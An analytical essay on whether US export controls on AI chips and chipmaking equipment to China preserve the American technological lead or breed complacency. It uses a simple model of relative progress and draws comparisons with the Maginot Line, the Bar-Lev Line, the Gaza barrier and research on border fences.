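# Do Technology Export Controls Protect a Lead or Breed Complacency?

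## What export controls are and what they are meant to protect

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Congress adopted its first comprehensive peacetime system in 1949, as the Cold War began, and some version of it has been in force almost ever since, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). The most disputed use of that system began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the latest of several revisions, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

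Supporters say the controls are holding China back. McGuire (2025), who had worked on export control policy at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that they are among the most powerful tools Washington has in its technological competition with China. Critics answer that restricted technology still reaches China, and that the controls give China a reason to build what it used to buy, which is the main charge in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). They also worry that controls distract the United States from working to stay ahead. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and asks for far more public money for chip research and engineers.

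These positions are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Tao (2026) cites Chinese analysts who expect that tighter rules could partly constrain China's access to computing power, while demand for cheap AI services could speed the move to domestic chips. A control can work at first and become less effective later, so it matters what the government wanted it to achieve.

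### The list, the licence and the buyer

The legal basis for American controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's entry, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can refuse a licence even for an unlisted product if it is going to a military user.

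The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and if a department doesn't respond in that time, BIS assumes it has no objection. The standard of review often decides the outcome. Until January 2026, BIS judged applications to sell China the H200, the second-best AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, under a "presumption of denial". Some lawyers regard that standard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS then began reviewing applications for the same chip case by case, on condition that an American laboratory test the chips first.

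Some controls apply to specific buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List* names foreign organisations that it reasonably believes are involved, or are likely to become involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. The list began in February 1997 as a warning to exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation the items specified in its entry, which can include many that are not on the control list.

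A listed company can still receive exports under license, so the common term "blacklisted" is misleading. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, were both on the list when BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to them between November 2020 and April 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives this figure and also notes that the licensing guidance for Huawei restricted 5G technology but not 4G.

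American export rules also apply to items of American origin wherever they are in the world. They cover a foreign product too if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. That share is generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, but for certain sensitive items any amount is enough, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

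The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product that contains nothing American. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the product only has to come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose major equipment does. For example, a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may never pass through the United States, but its sale can still need a licence from Washington if a key machine in the factory is a direct product of the specified American technology. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover chips that any firm in the world made for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment.

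If the target of an export control can buy an equivalent item elsewhere, American firms lose the sale and the target gets the goods anyway. Since 1969, Congress has told the government to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether a comparable item is on sale elsewhere in sufficient quantity. The same worry led Washington to coordinate its Cold War embargo with its allies through a committee called CoCom.

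### Why AI chips and chipmaking machines are controllable

Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. The chips that supply it depend on several chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain that few firms can perform and that buyers cannot easily replace. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says the United States and a few democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs to them. The tightest chokepoint is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, a February 2024 assessment, says the Netherlands has a virtual monopoly on the most critical equipment, the extreme ultraviolet machines made by the Dutch company ASML. In the summer of 2023, China's leading lithography firm was promising a machine for 28-nanometre chips, while the industry's most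 advanced chips were at 2 to 3 nanometres. These figures are labels for generations of chipmaking, and smaller means newer. The United States therefore needs Dutch agreement to keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and the Dutch have blocked their sale there.

The machines are also easier to police than the chips. Manufacturers build them in small lots, and they are heavy and hard to move, install and maintain. Chips are made by the million and are easy to hide, often inside other equipment, so CSIS is more optimistic about controls on the machines. Ansgar Baums, writing for the Stimson Center, doubts that any chokepoint lasts. He points out that "chokepoint" has no agreed definition, that chip engineers usually find more than one route to a goal, and that ASML's own executives consider technological leadership more fleeting than policy people do. This is a fair objection to relying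 on a chokepoint indefinitely, but one could still last for years.

### Denial, delay, cost and bargaining

The country that imposes a barrier to keep its lead (the leader) may have several aims toward the country it hopes to hold back (the target). It may want to deny the target the technology entirely, or at least while it matters. It may accept that the target will get the technology eventually and try to delay it. It can also settle for leaving the target with an inferior version or making it pay more for the same result. Or it can use the control as bargaining power and give it up in return for a concession.

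American policy has included all four. According to CSIS, the October 2022 rules denied China advanced chips, foreign tools for making its own chips, and foreign components for making its own tools. The Congressional Research Service also records an intention to delay China by slowing its development. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, presented export controls as a way to impose costs, pointing to sanctions that had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. Bargaining followed in 2025. BIS told makers of chip-design software in May that they needed licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

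Whether a control "worked" depends heavily on which of these aims it is judged against. Huawei lost access to American technology in 2019, but in 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made, by most accounts, on imported machines. If the aim was denial, the control plainly failed. It looks more successful as a way to delay Huawei, since the chip was some generations behind the frontier, though nobody can say exactly how much of that gap the controls caused without knowing when SMIC would have made the chip anyway. The controls probably raised costs as well. CSIS expected lower yields and higher costs than with the best Western equipment, but warned that companies with cheap state-backed capital could tolerate both. The control also lost value as a source of bargaining power, because Washington has less to offer a buyer who can get the same product at home.

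The software controls, by contrast, succeeded as a bargaining tool, at least in restoring a supply of magnets that China had restricted, but they blocked access to the software for only about five weeks. The aims can also undermine each other. Former American officials complained that trading controls for commercial concessions broke with a past practice of refusing such deals, and a country that has seen one control traded away has reason to press for the removal of others.

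One version of the bargaining aim calls for selling chips to China, on the theory that China's dependence on American compute gives the United States leverage. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes this view to Jensen Huang, the longtime head of Nvidia, and others. People who hold it would welcome a rise in chip sales to China, which those who want to deny China the chips would consider a defeat.

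### "As large of a lead as possible"

A lead is how far the target trails the leader, usually measured in time. If Chinese models can do in June what American models could do the previous December, the lead is six months.

A lead can also be measured in compute. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and estimates that the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold with strict enforcement and sixfold otherwise. Converting that ratio into months requires a theory of how compute turns into better AI. The advantage also depends on how well China's chip factories do, so it can't be credited entirely to export controls. For 2030, Rhodium projects a fivefold advantage under strict controls if the factories do well, and the same advantage under a policy of selling China access to American compute if they do badly.

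American policy used to follow what National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The line between permitted and forbidden technology could therefore move up as the frontier did. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), delivered on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October rules, replaced this approach. It said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips".

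The change of doctrine helps explain why those rules drew the line for "advanced" logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres, a choice that puzzled the industry. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, objects that leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. The choice would be a mistake on a sliding scale, but it makes sense if the goal is the largest possible lead. If the line stays fixed and holds the target country at an older generation, the gap widens every time the leader advances. The plan fails if the target country can advance past the line on its own.

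Sullivan's other phrase, "small yard, high fence", meant that the government would pick a narrow set of technologies that matter most for security (the yard) and guard them strictly (the fence), leaving other trade alone. Triolo argues that the yard soon stopped being small. His stronger evidence is the growth of the Entity List, to which he counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added since 2022. He overreaches when he treats biotechnology and clean energy as part of the yard because Sullivan called them national security imperatives. In the September speech, Sullivan named them as priorities for the whole technology strategy, including public investment and talent, and he gave only chips as an example when he spoke of the largest possible lead.

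Congress had already put some limits on export controls in the 2018 Act. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* permits controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. The same section also requires the government to keep evaluating how they affect American technological leadership. Triolo says nobody did a cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 rules. "Full consideration" need not mean a formal study, but without one there is no official forecast to check the results against.

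### Static barriers and complacent leaders

A static barrier keeps the same rules or position while the technology and the opponent change. The American chip controls as a whole are not static, since BIS has kept revising them, but a particular threshold can stay fixed for a year or more while Nvidia designs a chip that falls just under it.

A leader is complacent if it does less to stay ahead, or watches less closely, than it would have without export controls. It can do one without the other. A government might leave an old rule untouched because it has put its energy into research, or rewrite its rules every year while its own laboratories decline.

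A hypothetical example shows why the charge of complacency matters. Suppose the leader and the target each make twelve months of progress a year, so the lead holds steady. A barrier then cuts the target's progress to nine months, and the lead grows by three months a year. If the leader relaxes and its own progress drops to ten months, the lead grows by only one. If the leader's progress drops to eight, the target starts catching up, even though the barrier is still slowing it as intended.

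The last clause of the definition, "without the barrier", makes the charge hard to prove, because a leader protected by a barrier may be complacent for other reasons. In his own speech, Sullivan blames American "complacency and inherent openness" for letting rivals gain ground in the 2000s, so a country can evidently be complacent without a barrier. The charge is true only if the barrier made the leader's effort (research spending, recruitment, the pace of new products) lower than it would otherwise have been. Good evidence would be legislators or executives citing the target's exclusion as their reason for cutting or postponing something. If a company trims its research budget because the controls lost it its Chinese customers, the cause is lost sales rather than complacency, and the remedy is different.

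Evidence of complacency in monitoring would be that officials stopped tracking the target country's progress because they assumed export controls were enough, and then missed advances they could have seen. Surprise alone is weak evidence, since governments without such controls are surprised too.

By these standards, much of what critics have written is still a warning rather than a finding. CSIS cautioned in February 2024 that complacency about the limits of Chinese capabilities "may not be justified", and its later paper argues that controls cannot replace investment. Neither shows that controls reduced investment. Sullivan's speech is weak evidence to the contrary, since he set protection beside investment, talent and alliances, and celebrated a new law with $52 billion for the American chip industry. But that law came before the October controls, and Sullivan was still asking Congress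 to appropriate money for the basic research it had authorised. Measuring the effect of controls on investment would require an estimate of what the United States would have spent without them, which is missing.

According to Rhodium Group, the AI developer Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls hold that AI may soon become dangerous enough to warrant limits on how fast American companies develop it, and that the United States can accept such limits only if controls also slow China. A country that followed this advice would be deliberately giving up part of its lead for safety. That shouldn't be called complacency, even though it fits the definition of doing less to stay ahead because of the barrier. The choice should be judged by whether the lead is as large as the country believes.

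## How a barrier buys time, and what decides how much

A leader that is twelve months ahead today may be further ahead in two years, or hardly ahead at all, depending on how fast each country moves. A barrier affects the lead by changing those speeds. Simple arithmetic shows how much time a barrier can buy and how the leader can lose that time again. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for the United States or China.

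### A model of the lead

Measure progress in months of the leader's normal pace, so that a leader working as usual makes one month of progress per month. Call the starting lead L, the leader's speed v and the target's speed s. After T months, the lead is:

L + (v − s)T

Suppose the lead L is 12 months and the leader's speed v is 1. With no barrier, the target moves at 1.2, because a country that can copy avoids many of the leader's mistakes. After 24 months the lead has shrunk to 7.2 months. If a barrier cuts the target's speed to 0.8, the lead grows to 16.8 months over the same period, which is 9.6 months more than without the barrier.

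| Case | v | s | Lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Barrier | 1.0 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Barrier, leader slackens a little | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14.4 |
| Barrier, leader slackens a lot | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

If complacency slows the leader to 0.9, the leader loses a quarter of the gain. Complacency cancels the whole gain when it slows the leader by as much as the barrier slows the target. The barrier in this example is strong, so v would have to fall to 0.6, a drastic loss of effort. If the barrier had cut the target's speed only from 1.2 to 1.1, a leader at 0.9 would have lost everything it gained.

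Suppose that after those 24 months the target has built its own suppliers, and substitution raises its speed to 1.3, faster than it would have been without the barrier. If the leader has kept up its effort, the 9.6 months gained shrinks by a tenth of a month each month and is gone after another 96 months. The target draws level before then, in month 80, compared with month 60 without the barrier. By month 120 the leader is twelve months behind either way, and after that it would have been better off without the barrier.

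Complacency and substitution together do much more damage than either does alone. If the leader runs at 0.9 throughout and the target speeds up to 1.3 after month 24, the target catches up in month 60, the same month it would have without a barrier.

The formula treats every month of lead as equally valuable, which is often wrong. Once the target passes some threshold, it may have enough for its purposes even if it is still behind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued that China could still put 100,000 chips in one place, matching the largest American training runs of the time, and that one well-supplied Chinese laboratory mattered more than the national totals. Similarly, a country that can fight with older components, as Russia has with chips from dishwashers, loses less when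 it is denied new ones.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a lead compounds. A chip policy specialist, replying to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, argues that a two- or three-year advantage in compute could be decisive because better AI helps engineers design better chips, software and data centres. In that case, v would rise as the leader pulled ahead, and the 9.6 months could grow instead of shrinking.

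### Concentration of supply

The more concentrated supply is, the harder it is for the target to buy elsewhere. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* that some global networks offer few alternatives because businesses prefer to connect to whatever is already well connected, which concentrates traffic in a few hubs. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted cheaper and safer messages, but the hub they created also allowed governments to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman call this the "chokepoint effect".

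A government can also use a hub to watch what passes through it. This is known as the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Cutting a country off from the hub conflicts to some extent with watching it, since a country that has stopped using the hub reveals nothing there.

A government needs legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders, to get information from it or use it to cut off other states. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States can make internet companies hand over information but has no institutions for ordering them to cut off other states. Washington and its allies can do both with SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels, as long as they agree.

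For chipmaking machines, that agreement is expensive for some allies. ASML made 29 per cent of its 2023 sales to customers in China, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a briefing from ICLE, a law and economics research centre. American policy has also been hard for allies to plan around. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how President Trump scrapped his predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and then relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress pushed to tighten them.

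Farrell and Newman expect hubs to last because individual companies can't easily abandon them. A bank that left SWIFT on its own would lose its connection to the other banks. That reasoning applies only partly to ASML. A Chinese factory with an equally good Chinese machine could use it without persuading other factories to switch. Governments will also pay for alternatives that no company would fund. Farrell and Newman mention that Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. ASML's hold on the market therefore depends mostly on how hard its machines are to reproduce.

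### What makes a technology hard to copy

A latecomer can study what the leader built and avoid paying for failed experiments, a benefit known as the "advantage of backwardness". Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this advantage has shrunk greatly for advanced weapons because the weapons have become so complex. Their argument challenges the assumption, common among scholars of international relations, that copying is easy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Every additional part can interfere with others, and engineers find many of the problems only by building and testing.

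Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and can't fully write down. It is also spread across large organisations, so no single defector or stolen file could supply all of it. Even the original inventor can lose it. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and nearly all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

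Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made existing ones obsolete. Germany copied it within three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience building warships and the admiral in charge had obstructed research on turbines. China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017. China had gained access through hacking to some fifty terabytes of data, including American stealth designs, and it spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. In 2018 the J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22, which had been in service since 2005.

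The F-22 took about twenty years to develop, so China needed roughly as long as the United States and produced a worse aircraft. In the model's terms, the comparison suggests that copying no longer pushes s well above 1, but it doesn't show that the target must be slower than the leader. The two cases are also a century apart and differ in many ways besides complexity. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) finds the argument strong for very high-tech systems that draw on a wide range of industries, but not for every kind of military technology.

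Chipmaking machines fit that description well, but AI models fit it less well because they are software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that advantages disappear within months. If both arguments are right, a barrier is more likely to slow the supply of computing hardware than the spread of ideas about how to use it.

Tacit knowledge also affects what a government should restrict. According to Gilli and Gilli, people pass it on best face to face. American rules limit the help that "US persons" may give to advanced chip factories in China, and these limits could do more than keeping a blueprint secret.

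### Absorption and the pace of the frontier

Absorption is a country's ability to use, spread and improve on acquired technology. It depends on laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. When absorption is poor, even a leaky barrier can appear to work. Soviet spies, for example, obtained the secrets of quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were too imprecise to make them.

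China's chip industry has absorbed much more. By July 2022, SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, using older equipment to build up each pattern in several exposures. Producing them in quantity was harder. ICLE cites the analyst Gregory Allen, who says that controls held SMIC's monthly output to the low tens of thousands of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. A target can therefore be close behind in what it knows how to make but far behind in how much it can use, and a single value of s doesn't capture that difference.

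The leader also has to put its own inventions to use. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while their government is slow to adopt them. China might get the technology later but adopt it faster. A year's lead in the laboratory would then be worth little to the American armed forces.

A delay also hurts more when the frontier is moving faster. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the chips most AI companies rely on doubled their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI work, every 1.43 years. At that rate, a buyer stuck with today's best chip would have about a quarter of the leading speed in three years and less than a tenth in five. A fixed limit on performance tightens at the same rate relative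 to the frontier. Because this tightening comes entirely from the leader's progress, the barrier weakens if the leader slows down.

A change in the rules can reverse years of tightening at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the latest relaxation could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At the pace of progress they measured, that would cut the gap from about six and a half years to a little over two and a half. These figures are for individual chips, and a buyer can make up some of the difference by using more of them. Memory capacity and bandwidth, which also limit AI work, have taken more than three years to double, so a fixed limit on memory would tighten more slowly.

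### Whether powerful AI comes soon

The value of a delay depends on what happens before it ends. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and give its owner a large military advantage. ICLE contrasts his view with that of the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks the controls are creating a competitor in an industry the United States dominates. If such AI is ten years away, China may have its own advanced chips by then, and American companies will have lost sales in the meantime.

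In the illustration above, if a decisive event comes in month 24, the leader is 16.8 months ahead instead of 7.2. If substitution has sped up the target's progress and the event comes in month 120, the barrier has made no difference. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, agrees that timing matters, and expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI has large effects soon. He also points out that training a model achieves little by itself. The economic and military benefits come from running it on a large scale, which takes a lot of compute, so a shortage of chips would hurt China even if it copied the best American models.

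In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei also suggested giving up six months of a two-year lead for safety. His company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from controls on them, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

A barrier can also come too late. Six months after it goes up, the barrier in the illustration has gained only 2.4 months. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that decisions about where to build chip factories can't affect AI before 2028, and that if AI develops gradually, what matters is who puts it to good use. Its author first applied this argument to export controls too, but conceded after an exchange with a commenter, Erich Grunewald, that controls on chips probably do matter. Another commenter argued that they matter most between 2025 and 2035, before China is likely to catch up in chipmaking.

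Forecasts of AI progress changed considerably during 2026. In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that AI progress had stalled, so under strict controls American companies would lose their Chinese customers for little benefit. Its reasoning about timing holds up, but its premise about progress doesn't. In October, Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* looked back at a prediction that AI models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

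The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date, 2040, for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029.

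If the shorter forecasts are right, the chip controls already in force are worth keeping, because chips sold to China now could be training and running models within a year or two. New controls on chipmaking machines would do less, since they would affect chip production first and AI models only later. If the longer forecasts are right, there is a stronger case for something like Thompson's proposal to sell China the chips and tighten the controls on the machines.

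On CSIS's forecast, the United States would instead benefit if decisive AI arrived late. CSIS thinks China can get enough chips for the next few years from modified American products, smuggling and its own factories, but that these sources will fall short by 2030, when a single leading model may need millions of chips. Thompson and CSIS disagree about whether China's chip supply will grow faster than the number it needs to compete, and knowing when powerful AI will arrive wouldn't settle that.

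## What fortified lines show about static defence

France built the Maginot Line to gain time, and the generals who planned it expected less of it than the modern metaphor implies. The name now stands for an expensive defence that makes people feel safer than they are, and calling chip controls a "technological Maginot Line" makes the same criticism of them.

### The Maginot Line

In the 1920s France had about 40 million people and Germany about 70 million. French troops still occupied the Rhineland, on Germany's western border, but they were due to leave, and French leaders expected Germany to rearm after that. France began building the Maginot Line in 1929 and had largely finished the main works ten years later. They cost around 3 billion francs and ran from Switzerland to Luxembourg in a belt 20 to 25 kilometres deep, with 142 forts, 352 smaller gun positions and about 5,000 blockhouses.

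France built the Maginot Line to make up for a shortage of soldiers. The line had to hold for about three weeks while the army mobilised. It was also meant to deter a frontal attack and push Germany to go through Belgium, where French and British mobile forces would fight it outside France. After that, the planners counted on a long war in which the Allies' greater resources would wear Germany down.

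The plan depended on France's alliance with Belgium. In 1936, after France did nothing to stop Hitler from sending troops back into the Rhineland, Belgium ended the alliance and declared itself neutral. France then extended the line along the Belgian border, but with much weaker fortifications, partly because the high water table there made deep tunnels difficult.

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked through the Low Countries, as the French had expected, and the best Allied troops advanced into Belgium to meet it. The main German armoured force came through the Ardennes, wooded hills just beyond the northern end of the main fortifications. General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, had thought an army would cross the Ardennes slowly enough for him to bring up reserves. Within five days the Germans had crossed the Meuse and were well inside France. They then drove to the Channel behind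 the Allied armies in Belgium, and many of those troops had to escape by sea from Dunkirk.

German attacks on the line itself had mixed results. La Ferté, a small isolated fort, fell after four days, and all 107 of its crew died. On 14 June, the day Paris fell, a German army attacked west of Saarbrücken and broke through as the French troops between the forts retreated. Another attack got through a weak section in the Vosges mountains, and a third failed near Wissembourg. But most of the main forts were intact when France signed an armistice on 22 June, and those facing Italy had contained the Italian advance.

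### Who was complacent in 1940?

The French public probably did have a false sense of security behind the Maginot Line. The historians J. E. and H. W. Kaufmann trace it to André Maginot, the war minister who drew attention to the work, and to newspapers that described the line as an impregnable wall.

The case against the generals is weaker. Another historian, Julian Jackson, calls the claim that the line made the army complacent and defence-minded unfounded. The war plan supports him, since the generals expected the Germans to go round the line and sent their best troops to stop them. They misjudged where the main attack would come and how fast. Historians also blame poor communications, scattered forces and a slow response to the breakthrough in the Ardennes.

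France's use of its troops is harder to justify. The line was supposed to save manpower, but in 1940 France had 36 divisions defending it, about a third of the army, against 19 German ones. Marc Romanych and Martin Rupp argue in their history of the line that moving the idle divisions north might have blunted the German advance. Complacency doesn't explain why the French command overprotected the strongest part of its frontier, because complacent generals would have trusted the fortifications and sent those men elsewhere.

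It is also hard to say that France would have done better without the line. France would have had to defend the same border with more men or accept a German attack there. The historian William Keylor considers building the line a sensible decision in 1929, when France couldn't count on British or American help.

### The Bar-Lev Line

Israel built the Bar-Lev Line along the eastern bank of the Suez Canal in 1968 and 1969, after capturing the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt. The line was a chain of small forts with a high sand rampart. Its garrisons were meant to watch the canal and delay a crossing until tanks, and then reservists, could arrive.

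On 6 October 1973 the forts held between 460 and 600 men. Egypt sent 32,000 infantry across the canal, and its engineers used high-pressure water pumps to wash gaps in the sand for vehicles. The Egyptians overran the line in less than two hours, although a fort called Budapest survived the first assault with help from the Israeli air force.

Israel had one division in Sinai that day, with 300 to 360 tanks, and it took two days to build up to three divisions and 640 tanks. The line had delayed the Egyptians by about two hours, and by the time the reinforcements were in place Egypt had 90,000 infantry and 980 tanks in the battle. Even so, the reinforcements changed the course of the war. On 14 October they beat back an Egyptian advance beyond the captured line, and the next day Israel began an operation to cross the canal westward.

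The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war, found that Israel had underestimated its enemies' intentions and capabilities, missed warning signs and been unprepared (Center for Israel Education, 2025). These findings mostly concern Israel's judgement of its enemies. Israeli commanders thought the line was impenetrable, which may have made them slower to call up reserves, but they could have misjudged Egypt's intentions even without forts on the canal.

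### The Gaza barrier

The barrier around Gaza was meant to stop armed groups from entering Israel over the border or through tunnels. DW reports that after a short war in 2021, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) concluded that the barrier's underground section had reduced infiltration to a minimum. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies attacked above ground. About 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the fence and on seven boats and six paragliders, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to the IDF findings in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

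The IDF's own investigations, published in 2025, link the barrier to complacency much more directly than anything in the French case. They found that the barrier had created a false sense of security and that the army had stationed fewer troops on the border because it trusted the barrier, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The army's regional command had assumed that, at worst, about 70 attackers would cross at two places. The fence was also one reason the army rated Hamas's ability to invade as very limited, according to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*.

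The effects were visible at Nahal Oz, a large base a few hundred metres from Gaza. It had a single soldier on guard when about 250 attackers took it over, according to Zitun's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. For several hours, Hamas effectively defeated the whole division responsible for the border. The army wrote in its report, quoted in the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, "There was no deep discussion of the question: What if we are wrong?"

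The barrier was also weaker than Israelis believed, according to the findings of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service (Michigan Public, 2025). Officials who worked on the project told the Israeli broadcaster N12 that much of the promised technology never arrived. The Jerusalem Post quotes one officer as saying that two robots patrolled the fence only when journalists came.

But the barrier wasn't the only reason for the thin defence. The army treated Gaza as a secondary threat behind Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and believed Hamas didn't want a large war. Three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered it to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. Israel might have moved some of those troops even without the barrier. The IDF was also investigating itself, and may have found it easier to blame a shared false belief than particular officers.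 *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that Israel still had no independent state commission of inquiry in October 2026.

### Do barriers usually fail?

People remember these lines because they failed dramatically, which makes them a poor sample of static defences. Even the Maginot Line was effective later in the war. In January 1945 American troops held part of it against a German armoured division whose officers had heard that it was "barely manned and constituted no obstacle". The division attacked twice and made only a small dent in the defences.

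Border fences provide a larger sample, although they face small groups rather than armies. The political scientists Nazli Avdan and Christopher Gelpi recorded fences built around the world since 1901, including 62 after the Second World War, and compared them with records of cross-border terrorist attacks. According to *Border fences reduce risk of transnational terrorist attacks, other effects unclear* (Diepenbrock, 2017), a fence lowered the probability of such an attack by 13 per cent a year. Newswise reports that the relative risk fell by at least 67 per cent. The two figures are consistent only if the first means percentage points, as when an annual risk of 19 per cent falls to 6 per cent.

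Linebarger and Braithwaite (2020), in *Do walls work?*, examined pairs of neighbouring countries around the world, year by year, to see whether militant violence in one spread to the other. Barriers reduced the spread only where governments could realistically monitor and police them. Rough terrain and poor roads made barriers less effective, because patrolling was harder there and militants preferred such places anyway. Gamelin, by contrast, had assumed that difficult ground would provide much of the defence in the Ardennes.

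David Carter and Luwei Ying doubt that walls do much against terrorism, according to Avdan and Rosenberg's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. The effect of fences is hard to measure because governments don't build them at random, and whatever led them to build one may also affect the number of attacks. Carter and Ying's *The Gravity of Transnational Terrorism* (2021) proposes a method from trade economics that filters out changes within each country. Rosenberg and Avdan's later study of 63 extremist groups, *Assessing border walls’ varied impacts on terrorist group diffusion* (2025), found that walls generally slowed the spread of the groups' violence, but much more for some groups than for others.

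Israel began building a barrier around the West Bank in 2002. In *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) compared attacks from 1999 to 2011 with the dates on which Israel completed each section. They conclude that suicide bombings fell substantially, contrary to leading scholars' view that only a change in the bombers' motives would reduce them.

Nanes and Bachus (2021), in *Walls and Strategic Innovation in Violent Conflict*, studied days on which Israel closed the checkpoints in that barrier. Because Israel may close checkpoints when it expects an attack, they used closures on Israeli holidays, which have little to do with the threat. Closing the checkpoints lowered the chance of at least one attack that day by about 10.7 percentage points. But on days when they were open, attacks were most likely immediately after a closure, so some attackers had probably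 just waited. During closures, a larger share of attacks involved knives, cars and petrol bombs, which people could get on either side of the barrier.

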